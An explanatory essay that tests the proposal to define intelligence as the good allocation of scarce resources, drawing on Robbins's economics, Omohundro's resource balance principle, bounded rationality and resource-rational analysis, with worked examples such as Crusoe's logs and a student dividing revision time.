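# Can intelligence be defined as the allocation of scarce resources?

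## What the proposal says and the economic ideas behind it

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Psychologists have associated it with learning, abstract thought and adjustment to new situations, while AI researchers mostly associate it with success in reaching goals. Some economists, AI researchers and cognitive scientists have suggested that being intelligent means using limited resources well, such as time, energy, attention, money or computation. The main ideas behind this proposal come from economics.

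In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the British economist Lionel Robbins describes Robinson Crusoe with a stock of wood that he cannot replace and that is too small for both a fire and a fence round his cabin. If Crusoe wanted only the fire, Robbins observed, his problem would be one of technique, and he could solve it by knowing how to make fires. Once he wants the fence as well, however skilled he is at making either, he has to decide how many logs each should get by weighing one want against the other, because any log he burns can't be used for the fence.

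### Three claims of different strength

The mildest way to relate Crusoe's intelligence to how he divides the wood is to treat scarcity as a condition under which intelligence shows itself. With unlimited wood he could burn and build as he pleased, and an onlooker would learn little about his mind. The AI researcher Pei Wang includes such a condition in his definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) similarly defines intelligence as a "resource-bounded capacity" to acquire, compress and deploy internal structure that improves prediction and control. Both definitions treat limited resources as a constraint and identify intelligence with adapting or building useful structure. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) raises the question of whether scarce energy, computation and data constrain intelligence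 in general as biology constrained human intelligence.

A bolder claim is that good allocation is one part of intelligence among several. The psychologist Stoddard listed "economy" as one of seven marks of intelligent activity, along with difficulty, abstractness, originality and others. On such a view, someone who manages time badly can still be very intelligent because of the other six.

The boldest claim, the allocation account, is that intelligence is the capacity to allocate scarce resources well among competing ends. The inventor Ray Kurzweil came close to it when he defined intelligence as the ability "to use optimally limited resources including time to achieve goals". If the account is right, two systems that allocate equally well are equally intelligent, whatever their other differences, and a brilliant person who wastes all their time is less intelligent than people suppose. Only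 this claim is an alternative to other definitions of intelligence, so it is the one that needs testing.

Defining intelligence as the allocation of scarce resources is a minority view. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 71 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. About five, including those of Wang, Stoddard and Kurzweil, mention economy, limited resources or limits on computation. The definition Legg and Hutter adopted, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, does not mention resources.

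The allocation account has no founding text, and its authors came to it from different directions. Michael Wellman (1995), a computer scientist, argued in *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* that every decision, and hence every computation, is about resource allocation. He was recommending a way to build AI systems and did not offer a definition of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, quoted Kurzweil and asked economists whether their measures of productivity could help to measure minds, but he left the question open. *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (2026) starts from needs and states that the primary goal of intelligence is to satisfy them using energy and time.

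This idea is easily confused with defining intelligence as efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses that definition in describing a benchmark of unfamiliar environments for AI agents, and scores a system by how few actions it needs to solve each one. The score measures how efficiently a system pursues a given end, whereas Crusoe has to decide how much to give each of several ends. He could use every log efficiently and still leave too little for the fire in order to finish the fence.

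### Robbins's definition and what happens when it is moved

Robbins proposed that economics studies human conduct "as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Most English-speaking economists at the time described their subject as the study of the causes of material welfare. He thought this was plainly wrong about what economists did, because the theory of wages explains an orchestra's wages just as it explains a sewage collector's, even though the orchestra's wages have nothing to do with material welfare.

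A person has something to economise only when four conditions hold together: they have several ends, the time and means for reaching them are limited, those means can serve more than one end, and the ends differ in importance. Robbins remarked that the manna that fell from heaven may have been scarce, but if nobody could exchange it or save it for later, nobody had a decision to make about it. A person with two ends of exactly equal importance is stuck, like the ass between two bundles of hay. When all four conditions hold, choosing means giving something up. Someone who wants to be both a philosopher and a mathematician, but learns too slowly to become both, must give up part of one wish.

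The definition picks out an aspect that any kind of behaviour can have. Growing potatoes has an economic aspect when it displaces something else the grower wanted, and so does writing philosophy. This breadth made the definition easy to apply in other fields. Robbins denied that it was original, and Howson (2004), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, notes that Robbins's footnote to it cites Carl Menger, Ludwig von Mises and other earlier economists. Sturn (2016), in *Scarce Means, Competing Ends*, describes articulate objections in the 1930s and wide endorsement only from the 1950s and 1960s. According to Backhouse and Medema (2009), in *Defining Economics*, the definition could then seem to justify economists' work in other social sciences, and applying it to intelligence extends it further.

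*L.S.E. Essays on Cost* recounts that textbooks came to define economics by "the economic problem", which is "the allocation of scarce resources among alternative ends". Intelligence can then be defined as the ability to solve that problem well. The definition of economics has to be adapted in this way because economics is a science and intelligence is an ability.

The proposal changes Robbins's definition in two ways. It drops the word "human", so that the definition can cover animals, machines and firms, and it adds the word "well". Robbins's definition fits both a spendthrift and a careful saver, since both allocate scarce means. A definition of intelligence needs a standard for judging which of them does it better, and Robbins's definition doesn't include one.

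Robbins's distinction between technique and economy also causes trouble when applied to intelligence. Knowing how to build a fire that wastes no heat looks like intelligence, yet Robbins would call it technique when it serves only one end. A defender of the allocation account can answer, as Wellman does, that even while Crusoe builds the fire, he is dividing attention and effort among the things he might try next. I think most readers would grant this, but if all thinking is allocation, then "good allocation" may be just another name for good thinking. Wellman recognized the problem and said that his own argument so far contained "only tautologies". He claimed that the account was useful in practice, because a designer who leaves resources out of the description has trouble expressing which courses of action are available, and one who ignores gradations of value cannot represent trade-offs.

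### Resource, scarcity, opportunity cost, marginal return

A resource is anything that can serve several ends but, once used for one, is no longer available for the others. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave nearly this definition and pointed out that whether something is a resource for an agent therefore depends on what the agent ultimately wants. Knowledge mostly doesn't fit the definition, because using it doesn't use it up. A cook still has a recipe after using it, though the hours spent learning it are gone.

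A resource is scarce when there is not enough of it for every end, so that choosing one end means giving up another. A resource can be vital without being scarce. People need air more urgently than almost anything else, but in ordinary circumstances they don't have to give up anything to breathe.

The opportunity cost of spending a resource is the value of the best alternative given up. The marginal return is the extra value gained from one more unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Crusoe has five logs and values each additional log as follows.

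| Log | Added value in the fire | Added value in the fence |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 8 |
| Second | 7 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 1 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 |

His best division is three logs for the fire and two for the fence, worth 34 in all. The third log on the fire adds 4, and its opportunity cost is the 3 it would have added to the fence. Moving a fourth log to the fire would add only 2 there and lose 5 at the fence. Burning all the logs yields 24. The fire has the higher value in every row of the table, but it should not get all the wood, because each log should go where its marginal return is highest, regardless of how important the fire is as a whole.

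The same reasoning applies to a machine. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) models an AI system with a fixed amount *B* of computation to spend on a task. The system uses an amount *p* for planning and has *B* − *p* left for carrying out the work. The value of the result is

Π(*p*) = Γ(*p*) − *M*(*p*) + *X*(*B* − *p*),

where Γ is the gain in coordination from planning, *M* is the damage done when a plan misdirects the work, and *X* is the output of the execution stage. The model assumes that further planning never adds more coordination than the planning before it, that its marginal damage never falls, and that execution has no increasing returns either. One more unit of planning then changes the value by Γ′(*p*) − *M*′(*p*) − *X*′(*B* − *p*), and the last term is the opportunity cost: work that the system could have done with that unit. If the best plan uses some of the budget but not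 all of it, this sum is zero there, and planning and execution have the same net marginal return. If even the first unit of planning brings less than the work it displaces, the system should not plan at all.

### Neutrality about ends, and whether scarcity comes first

Crusoe's table takes his wants as given. Robbins insisted on this, holding that economics is "entirely neutral between ends". He imagined a community of sybarites whom a preacher converts to asceticism. The rent of vineyards falls and the rent of quarries for church masonry rises, but the same economic categories still apply. If intelligence is defined as allocation, the same neutrality implies that a swindler and a nurse who allocate equally well are equally intelligent. People readily describe some swindlers as clever, so this implication counts in favour of the account.

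Laera (2025) criticises neutrality about ends in *Value neutrality and the question of ends in teleological economic definitions*, arguing that putting ultimate ends beyond rational examination is itself a substantive view of reason, one that favours skill with means over judgement about ends. Sturn reports a related argument by the economist Amartya Sen that an observer cannot call a set of choices inconsistent without some idea of what the chooser was trying to do. Sen's argument seems to me the more serious one for the allocation account. Someone who says that Crusoe divided his wood badly is already assuming how much he wanted the fence. The theorist can stay neutral about which ends are worthy, but must still specify the ends and their weights.

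Sturn also objects to taking scarcity as the starting point for analysis. Following David Hume, he treats it as a contingent circumstance. Hume described the extremes on either side of what John Rawls called "moderate scarcity," the condition in which property and exchange make sense. In abundance, nobody has to give anything up. In a besieged city or among the survivors of a shipwreck, people face hard choices, and prices may give little help with them. Robbins had conceded part of this by allowing that creatures might exist whose ends were so limited that every good was free to them.

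The allocation account does not imply that such creatures lack intelligence. It defines a capacity, and a capacity can go unused, as a swimmer's does on dry land. The siege does not refute the account either, because food in a siege is scarce and has alternative uses, though people there may be unable to weigh one more unit smoothly against another. Hume's cases are a stronger objection to the idea that scarcity explains everything of interest about a mind, since a person with ample means and time could still be curious and could understand things well or badly.

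### Two other uses of the same words

Several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, also use economic terms. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collects some of them. The AI company OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and his co-author Bhaskar proposed a test in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

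These definitions concern the value of what a system produces, while the allocation account concerns how it divides the resources it has. A machine could do most paid work while wasting a great deal of computation, and a subsistence farmer who divides a little water wisely among four fields earns almost nothing in any market. Suleyman's test is closest to the allocation account because investing is a kind of allocation, but it fixes a single goal, money, and judges success by market returns. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) illustrates the contrast by comparing AGI to the word processor, as a product that covers enough tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone, whatever the science of intelligence turns out to be.

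"Economic intelligence" also has an older meaning, in which intelligence is information. Citizendium's *Economic intelligence* defines it as an understanding of a country's money flows, investment policies, resources and capacity to produce. The CIA's *Adam Smith Examines Intel* describes intelligence in this sense as a scarce resource that its military and political users wrongly treated as an entitlement. The allocation account instead defines intelligence as the ability to allocate scarce resources.

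### Four tests for a definition

The word "intelligence" is vague, so no observation could show that one definition of it is true. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same problem with "probability". He used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one, and held that an explication can be more or less satisfactory but never strictly right or wrong. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's four criteria for a good explication to intelligence, as Wang had done earlier.

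The new concept must first be similar to the old one. Nobody would accept the time a person takes to run 100 metres as a definition of intelligence. But the two concepts need not match perfectly. Zoologists narrowed "fish" to exclude whales, which helped biology. The allocation account may likewise depart from common usage in some cases, but it would fail if it applied to a great many things that nobody calls intelligent, or excluded people whom everybody calls intelligent.

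Exactness requires each term to have one clear meaning. Chen warns against words whose meaning changes between people and machines, such as "memory", which one can add to a computer but not to a person. The same objection applies to "attention", and to "well" until someone specifies the ends and their weights.

A definition is fruitful if it leads to general laws, as the concept of temperature did. To judge this in advance, Chen asks whether researchers can feasibly test for the property, and whether those who do better on the test also do better in similar situations outside it. Carnap held that concepts that assign numbers are generally more fruitful than those that only rank things, and that ranking is more fruitful than sorting into classes. He added that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity exactly, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and dropped it.

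Simplicity is the least important of Carnap's four criteria. The criteria can conflict. For example, the speed at which someone solves 1,000 equations is simple and exact, but far from what people mean by intelligence. Chen therefore rejects any definition that does very badly on even one criterion, and defends a definition based on prediction. The allocation account fits into one sentence, but on Carnap's view this simplicity favours it only over rivals that do about as well on the other three criteria.

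## The case for defining intelligence as good allocation

The best argument for defining intelligence as good allocation is that everything else an intelligent creature does involves allocation. Someone who learns a language or proves a theorem uses hours and attention that could have gone to something else, and can use them well or badly.

### Every decision as an allocation

Wellman reached this view by asking what a computer's output is for. Computer scientists usually describe a program by the output it gives for each input, but Wellman pointed out that the output eventually affects what somebody does. People thought of computers as answering questions only because, in the early days, a human read the output and decided how to act. Without that human, the computer makes the decisions itself, and whatever course of action it chooses uses resources that the alternatives would have needed.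 Conversely, a complete record of how a system allocated its resources would show what it did and didn't do.

Wellman used this idea to criticise a principle of rationality that the AI pioneer Allen Newell proposed in 1982. Under Newell's principle, an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. Suppose a delivery robot can reach one customer by driving north and another by driving south, but has time for only one trip. Under the principle, it would select both. Newell left such conflicts to additional principles. Wellman considered these rather ad hoc, and wanted the basic principle to cover choices among activities that achieve goals to different degrees. Thinking in terms of allocation has an advantage here, because almost any agent worth studying has more goals than it can pursue at once.

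*Computational Concept of the Psyche* goes further by including the number of competing needs in the measure. It describes general intelligence as the ability to satisfy many needs together while dealing with threats, and ties its strength to the dimensionality and complexity of the space of needs. A thermostat would rank very low, however steadily it kept the temperature, because it regulates only one thing.

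### Limits and speed

In *What is intelligence?*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2011) makes scarcity essential to intelligence, defining it as "the ability to solve problems using limited resources". He included the limit because many tasks that seem to need intelligence become easy with unlimited computation. For example, a chess program that could follow every line of play to the end of the game would play perfectly without judging any positions.

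Real chess programs can't do this. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil (1999) estimates that looking one more half-move ahead (a move by one player) multiplies the computation by about five. A program therefore has to abandon lines that look hopeless for either side and spend its remaining time on the others. Choosing which lines to abandon is an allocation problem that arises only because computation is limited.

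In the same book, Kurzweil defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, and he emphasises time. He defends the time limits on IQ tests by imagining a large cat about to spring from a branch. A person who works out how to escape in a second or two is better off than one who needs several hours. He then applies the definition to evolution, which would outrank every human engineer if judged only by its products, such as the human brain. Because evolution took billions of years to produce that brain, he concludes that its IQ is "only infinitesimally greater than zero".

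Kurzweil adds that evolution can be smarter than people when programmers speed it up by simulating it on a computer a million or a billion times faster. This is true if the scarce resource is calendar time. If the scarce resource is computation, the simulated process is as wasteful as before, since it still tries as many bad designs for each good one. So whether the faster process is more intelligent depends on whether speed is a property of the mind or of the resources it uses. Kurzweil's definition doesn't settle this, and the question comes up whenever someone runs the same AI program on a faster chip.

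Kurzweil gave an earlier, narrower version of the definition in a 1991 interview quoted in TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050*. He described intelligence as using limited resources effectively through abstract reasoning, along with recognising patterns and solving problems in a limited time. The later version leaves out abstract reasoning and pattern recognition. This makes it easier to apply to animals and machines, but it also no longer excludes a system that uses its resources well without reasoning.

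### The mind as a steward of scarce resources

Wellman and Omohundro were thinking mainly of machines. Wojtowicz and Loewenstein (2023), in *Cognition*, make a similar case about people, proposing that cognitive scientists should see the mind as "a steward of scarce mental resources". They compare a person learning the video game Tetris to an economy going to war. In the Second World War, American shipyards were slow and costly when they began building Liberty ships, and became more efficient with experience. A new Tetris player likewise draws on many mental capacities, and later plays better while using fewer of them.

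Part of this improvement comes from shifting work from scarce mental resources to more plentiful ones. Working memory, which holds a few items in mind at a time, is useful for almost everything and therefore scarce. Perception is more specialised but can handle far more information. Wojtowicz and Loewenstein cite research on chess in which experts learn to see how strong a position is, so they can save the slow work of imagining future moves for the most promising lines. An expert who imagines moves no faster than a beginner can still play much better by imagining the right ones, so this part of chess skill fits the allocation account well.

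Deciding where to direct attention uses the same mental capacities that a person is trying to save. Wojtowicz and Loewenstein argue that feelings guide much of this allocation instead. On one theory they describe, the feeling of mental effort reflects the opportunity cost of continuing with a task, so how hard a task feels should depend on what else the person could be doing. This can be tested. Adding up the same column of figures should feel harder with an interesting book on the desk than in an empty room.

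They also compare hunger, shame and curiosity to prices. A baker can respond to the price of flour without knowing why the harvest failed. Similarly, a person deciding whether to eat alone in a restaurant can weigh hunger against embarrassment without calculating what either means for long-term survival. If they are right, people can allocate resources sensibly without knowing that they are doing so, and the allocation account need not assume that intelligent people calculate deliberately.

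Wojtowicz and Loewenstein proposed a way to study cognition and did not define intelligence. An argument from their proposal to the allocation account would have to show that people who differ in intelligence also differ in how well they allocate. Nearly everyone gets bored and finds hard work effortful, whatever their ability. The chess experts do direct their thinking differently from beginners, but they learned to do this by practising chess, and it may not help them divide their time between a job and a family.

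### The argument from wealth and power

Muehlhauser (2011), in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, objects to the goal-achievement account, which defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He argues that if Bill Gates gave someone ten billion dollars, that person could achieve many more goals in many more situations, but nobody would say the gift had made them more intelligent. He proposes defining intelligence as an agent's power to bring about what it wants across many environments, divided by the resources it uses. He calls this "efficient cross-domain optimization", a phrase he takes from Yudkowsky.

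The objection is sound, because a score that money alone can raise is partly a measure of money. But Muehlhauser's remedy, dividing by resources, is different from the allocation account and can give a different result, as Crusoe's wood shows. With five logs, Crusoe's best division was worth 34, or 6.8 per log. With only one log, he would burn it and gain 10. He is the same man and allocates his wood perfectly in both cases, but dividing by resources makes him almost 50% more intelligent when he has less wood. This happens whenever each additional unit of a resource adds less than the one before. Yudkowsky had already conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, during an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, that dividing by resources was a naive method.

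A fairer correction is to compare people who have the same resources. This removes the advantage of having ten billion dollars, but a defender of the goal-achievement account can adopt it too, by counting wealth among a person's circumstances and comparing people in the same circumstances. The correction also works when people have only one goal, and so no competing goals to allocate resources between. If two people want only to win a particular yacht race, and one wins because she can afford a faster boat, her victory is poor evidence of intelligence. Giving them identical boats makes the race fairer, even though each still has only one goal. The argument from wealth therefore supports taking resources into account, but leaves open whether intelligence consists in allocating them.

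The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presents a version of the argument that concerns power in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). He recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He allows that such people are very competent and clever, but thinks their power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make large numbers of people work with them, and that studying their brains in isolation would not explain it.

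Political authority is at least partly a resource in the sense used here, because a president who spends influence on one law may have less left for another. But Gates's beneficiary did nothing for the ten billion dollars, whereas Stalin, a cobbler's son, spent decades gaining power. If we correct for all of that power as a resource, we also leave out whatever planning went into getting it. The same would be true of an entrepreneur who started with nothing and made ten billion dollars.

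The allocation account can avoid this by looking at what each person started with and counting later gains as returns on how they used it. Stalin then looks extremely intelligent again, which is the conclusion Patel wanted to avoid. A defender could reply that luck and other people's choices account for much of his rise. One reader of Patel's essay also mentioned charisma, desire for power and tolerance for risk. These traits are hard to classify, since a charismatic person can charm one colleague and still have charm for the next. The allocation account's definition doesn't count them as resources, so correcting for resources would not remove their effect.

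Patel mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, as an example of great ability without power. On the allocation account, how intelligent Trevithick was depends on what he wanted. He seems to have allocated his efforts badly if he wanted to be comfortable in old age, but he may have allocated them very well if he cared much more about engines than about money. Patel never proposes allocation as the alternative. He considers skill with abstract concepts instead, and observes that the most powerful people do not have the most of that either.

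### The resource balance principle

The argument from wealth leaves "good allocation" undefined. Omohundro supplied a general condition for it, which he called the resource balance principle. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he derived it from a programming problem. Two programs share a fixed amount of space *S*, and the aim is to minimize their total running time. More space usually makes a program faster, because it can store answers it would otherwise have to recompute. At the extreme, a program with enough space could be one large table of answers. But each additional unit of space usually saves less time than the one before.

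If the first program gets an amount *s*, the total running time is

*T*₁(*s*) + *T*₂(*S* − *s*).

When both programs get some of the space, the total time is shortest where *T*₁′(*s*) = *T*₂′(*S* − *s*). At that point, a little more space would save the same amount of time in either program. The reasoning is the same as for Crusoe's logs. Omohundro compared the two programs to gases on either side of a piston, which moves until the pressure is the same on both sides.

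He then applied the reasoning to anything a system can divide among its parts, including memory, learning time and effort spent on proving theorems. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) puts the principle in terms of expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. One more unit of a resource should add the same expected utility whichever part of the system receives it. He expected that AI systems capable of redesigning themselves would correct any imbalance, whatever their goals.

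A student with ten hours to revise for two exams can use the same principle. Suppose that *x* hours on history add 6√*x* marks and *y* hours on chemistry add 8√*y* marks, with *x* + *y* = 10. The marginal returns are 3/√*x* for history and 4/√*y* for chemistry. They are equal when *y*/*x* = 16/9, which means 3.6 hours on history and 6.4 on chemistry. A little more time on either subject would then add about 1.6 marks an hour.

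| Hours on history | Hours on chemistry | Marks from history | Marks from chemistry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 20.2 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 13.4 | 17.9 | 31.3 |
| 6.4 | 3.6 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 30.4 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 25.3 | 25.3 |

Allocation matters here. A student who notices that chemistry is worth more and spends all ten hours on it loses a fifth of the marks available. Moving one minute from chemistry to history would gain that student about 0.77 marks in history and lose about 0.02 in chemistry.

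But the table also shows that a crude rule can do almost as well as the best division. Splitting the time equally requires no knowledge of the two subjects and loses only 1 per cent. Even a student who reverses the best division loses only 4 per cent. Near the best division the marginal returns are almost equal, so moving some time from one subject to the other gains nearly as much as it loses. In a problem like this, a brilliant allocator would score barely higher than someone who always divides the time in half.

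The equal split does well because the two subjects are worth similar amounts. If history added only 1√*x* marks and chemistry 10√*y*, the equal split would earn 24.6 marks out of a possible 31.8. Spending all ten hours on chemistry would earn 31.6, and the best division would give history only about six minutes. Splitting equally and concentrating on the better subject are therefore each nearly perfect in one case and poor in the other. A defender of the allocation account can reasonably say that recognising which rule suits the situation shows intelligence, even when the rule itself is trivial.

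Equal marginal returns also do not guarantee a good allocation. The principle gives the right answer here because each additional hour adds less than the one before. Early in learning a subject, each hour may instead make the next more productive. If the marks earned in each of two subjects equalled the square of the hours spent on it, five hours on each would satisfy the principle and earn 50 marks in total, while ten hours on either one would earn 100.

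Working out the best division also takes time, which comes out of the same ten hours. In the original example, a student who spent twelve minutes on the calculation and then divided the remaining 9.8 hours perfectly would earn 31.3 marks, the same as one who split the ten hours equally without calculating. With any longer calculation, the student would do worse than with an equal split. Omohundro raised the general problem in his talk, where he considered whether a system that thinks about how to think might go on doing so forever. He answered that at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further, and the system should then stop thinking and act.

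## Thinking as a use of limited time and computation

Omohundro's answer is that a system should stop thinking once acting has a higher expected utility, but this leaves open how the system could tell when to stop. Several researchers have worked this out for the case where thought is the scarce resource. They built on bounded rationality, an idea the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon developed in the 1950s.

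Economists commonly assumed that a rational person chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Simon objected that real people and firms have too little time and too limited an ability to deliberate to work out which action that is. He suggested that they "satisfice", taking the first option that meets a preset standard. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who can choose among seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, this person can take it without looking at the remaining five.

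Someone who satisfices still has to decide how high to set the standard. A person with plenty of time and a low standard will miss better gambles. Simon later described the general problem as finding the best decision "net of computational costs", and computer scientists formulated this problem mathematically.

### When to stop thinking

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of the time spent. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this definition around 1990 for programs that choose their own next step of reasoning. In symbols,

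VOC(*c*) = E[*V*(after *c*)] − *V*(now) − cost(*c*),

where *c* is a step of thought, such as imagining a chess move, and *V* is the expected utility of whichever action looks best at the time. E is the average over the results that the step might have.

Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Computational rationality*, describe a driver on the way to an important presentation who sees a traffic jam ahead, just before the last exit for several miles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying on the highway will take 30 minutes. The side roads cross two drawbridges and take 20 minutes if both are passable, but 50 minutes otherwise. Each bridge has a 60% chance of being passable, independently of the other, so there is a 36% chance that both are. The side roads therefore take 39.2 minutes on average, and a driver who had to choose at once should stay on the highway.

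But the driver could pull over and try to remember the bridge timetable. Knowing about both bridges would allow the driver to take the side roads only when they are faster, which cuts the average journey to 0.36 × 20 + 0.64 × 30 = 26.4 minutes. Thinking saves 3.6 minutes on average, so its value is 1.6 minutes if it takes two minutes and −1.4 minutes if it takes five, in which case the driver should keep going.

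In *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of Russell and Wefald's work, Liu (1999) writes that computation is pointless when the time lost outweighs the improvement in the decision, or when no result could change the decision. The second case would apply if the side roads took at least 35 minutes even with both bridges passable. The driver would then stay on the highway whatever the timetable was, so even a few seconds spent thinking about the timetable would be wasted.

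A full calculation of a thought's value has to include every later thought it might lead to, so programs often estimate the value of each step as if it were the last. This shortcut can make the driver stop thinking too soon. After working out that the first bridge is passable, the driver would still expect the side roads to take 32 minutes, and would stay on the highway. Thinking about only one bridge therefore has no value, although thinking about both does. If each bridge takes half a minute to work out, and the driver skips the second when the first is impassable, the plan takes 0.8 minutes of thought on average and saves an average of 2.8 minutes overall. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed that people take the same shortcut. Lieder and Griffiths report that this proposal correctly predicted people's suboptimal searches for information in a simple choice task.

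When thought improves a decision gradually, each additional second usually helps less than the one before. It is best to stop when the benefit of another second no longer exceeds the harm of waiting. Gershman and colleagues describe an emergency medicine program that applied this rule to a patient with breathing trouble. Further calculation narrowed the program's estimate of the patient's condition, but the patient could get worse during the delay. The program repeatedly estimated the net value of calculating further and recommended a treatment when that value fell to zero.

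### From the best action to the best program

The driver in the example knew all the probabilities and costs. A real machine needs time to estimate them, and choosing the best computation is often harder than making the original decision. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) addresses this problem by applying the standard of rationality to programs instead of actions.

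By the classical standard, a perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, given what it has observed. A program playing tournament chess on a personal computer could in principle find the right move by searching every line of play to the end, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. No program the computer can run meets the classical standard, so failing to meet it reveals little about how well the computer is programmed.

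Russell and Subramanian defined a bounded-optimal agent as one that runs the program

*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), taken over all programs *l* in *L*(*M*).

*M* is the machine, *L*(*M*) is the set of programs it can run, and *E* is a set of environments with a probability for each. *V* is the expected utility of running the program on the machine in those environments, and "argmax" means the program with the highest *V*. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can run an enormous but finite number of programs, so at least one of those that play legal chess has the best expected results in tournaments, although nobody knows which.

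*V* depends only on a program's overall results, so it already accounts for any harm from slow thinking, including thinking about how to think. A program that plays quickly and sometimes blunders may be bounded-optimal if every more careful program would lose more games by running out of time.

Russell and Subramanian apply the definition to a machine that must sort each letter before the next one arrives. In their numerical example, a machine can run three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. When time runs out, the machine uses the best result it has, and an unfinished procedure is worth nothing. The table gives the expected value of four programs under three kinds of deadline.

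| Program | Deadline at 10 seconds | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast procedure only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Medium procedure only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Slow procedure only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| All three, fastest first | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The slow procedure is best with a ten-second deadline but useless with a six-second one. When the deadline is uncertain, it has only a 30% chance of finishing, and the medium procedure does better. The best program therefore depends on the environment as well as the machine. An engineer who knows how often letters arrive can install the right program beforehand, so the machine does not have to compute which one is best.

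### Resource-rational analysis

Resource-rational analysis applies bounded optimality to people. It explains a mental process as the best use of limited time and computation. For a single decision, Lieder and Griffiths define the best heuristic, or rule of thumb, as

*h*\* = argmax {E[*u*(result)] − E[cost(*t*, *ρ*, *λ*)]},

taken over all the heuristics that a human brain can carry out. The first term is the expected utility of the decision. The cost depends on the time *t* that the heuristic takes, the mental resources *ρ* that it ties up, and the opportunity cost *λ* of each unit of those resources per unit of time.

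Researchers begin a resource-rational analysis by stating the problem that a mental ability solves. They make assumptions about which mental operations people can perform and how much time and computation each takes, and derive the best procedure under those assumptions. They then compare the procedure's predictions with people's behaviour, and revise the assumptions if the two differ substantially.

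Such an analysis can make sense of behaviour that looks foolish. Suppose exactly one of two buttons pays out on each turn, and it is the left one 70% of the time. Always pressing left wins 70% of turns. People in experiments like this usually press left about 70% of the time, which wins only 58% of turns. Lieder and Griffiths describe a possible explanation, in which people imagine one outcome and act on it. Edward Vul and colleagues calculated that imagining a single outcome is the best policy when acting takes at most three times as long as imagining. Higher stakes make it worthwhile to imagine more outcomes, and people do choose the better option more often as payments rise.

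Studies using the same approach have also found that people can think too much. In experiments where participants judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and earn more by making many accurate judgements, they gather more evidence than the best policy requires.

### Tests on estimation and planning

People's estimates tend to stay too close to whatever number they start from, a bias called anchoring. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. People's estimates of the number of countries were then too close to the number on the wheel. They may have started from that number, adjusted towards a more plausible answer and stopped too early. The resource-rational explanation is that they stopped when further adjustment no longer seemed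 worth the time.

Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this by varying the penalties for time and error. They recruited 30 people online and excluded six who had misunderstood the task. The others predicted when a traveller would board a bus, using the timetable and examples of earlier departures. Each person made 20 predictions under each of four conditions. The penalty for time was either zero or 30 points a second, and the penalty for error was either zero or 10 points per unit. The table shows how far people moved from their estimated starting guess towards the true time.

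| | Errors free | Errors costly |
|---|---|---|
| Time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costly | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Charging for time reduced the average adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0%, and charging for errors raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%. Lieder and colleagues found both effects again in a second experiment, in which they supplied the starting numbers.

These results fit the resource-rational explanation, but almost any theory in which people respond to incentives would predict changes in the same direction. It is harder to tell whether people adjusted by the best amount. When they lost points for time but not for errors, they would have earned the most by clicking immediately, yet they still moved about a fifth of the way. They may have cared about being right even when it earned them nothing. The stakes were also tiny, since a perfect prediction earned one cent.

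Researchers have tested planning with an online game in which players guide a cartoon spider through a web. In one experiment, 95 people chose routes of three moves, gaining or losing 5 or 10 points at each location. They could click on a location to reveal its value before setting off, but each click made them wait three seconds. The clicks let the researchers observe which possibilities each person considered, in what order, and when they stopped looking.

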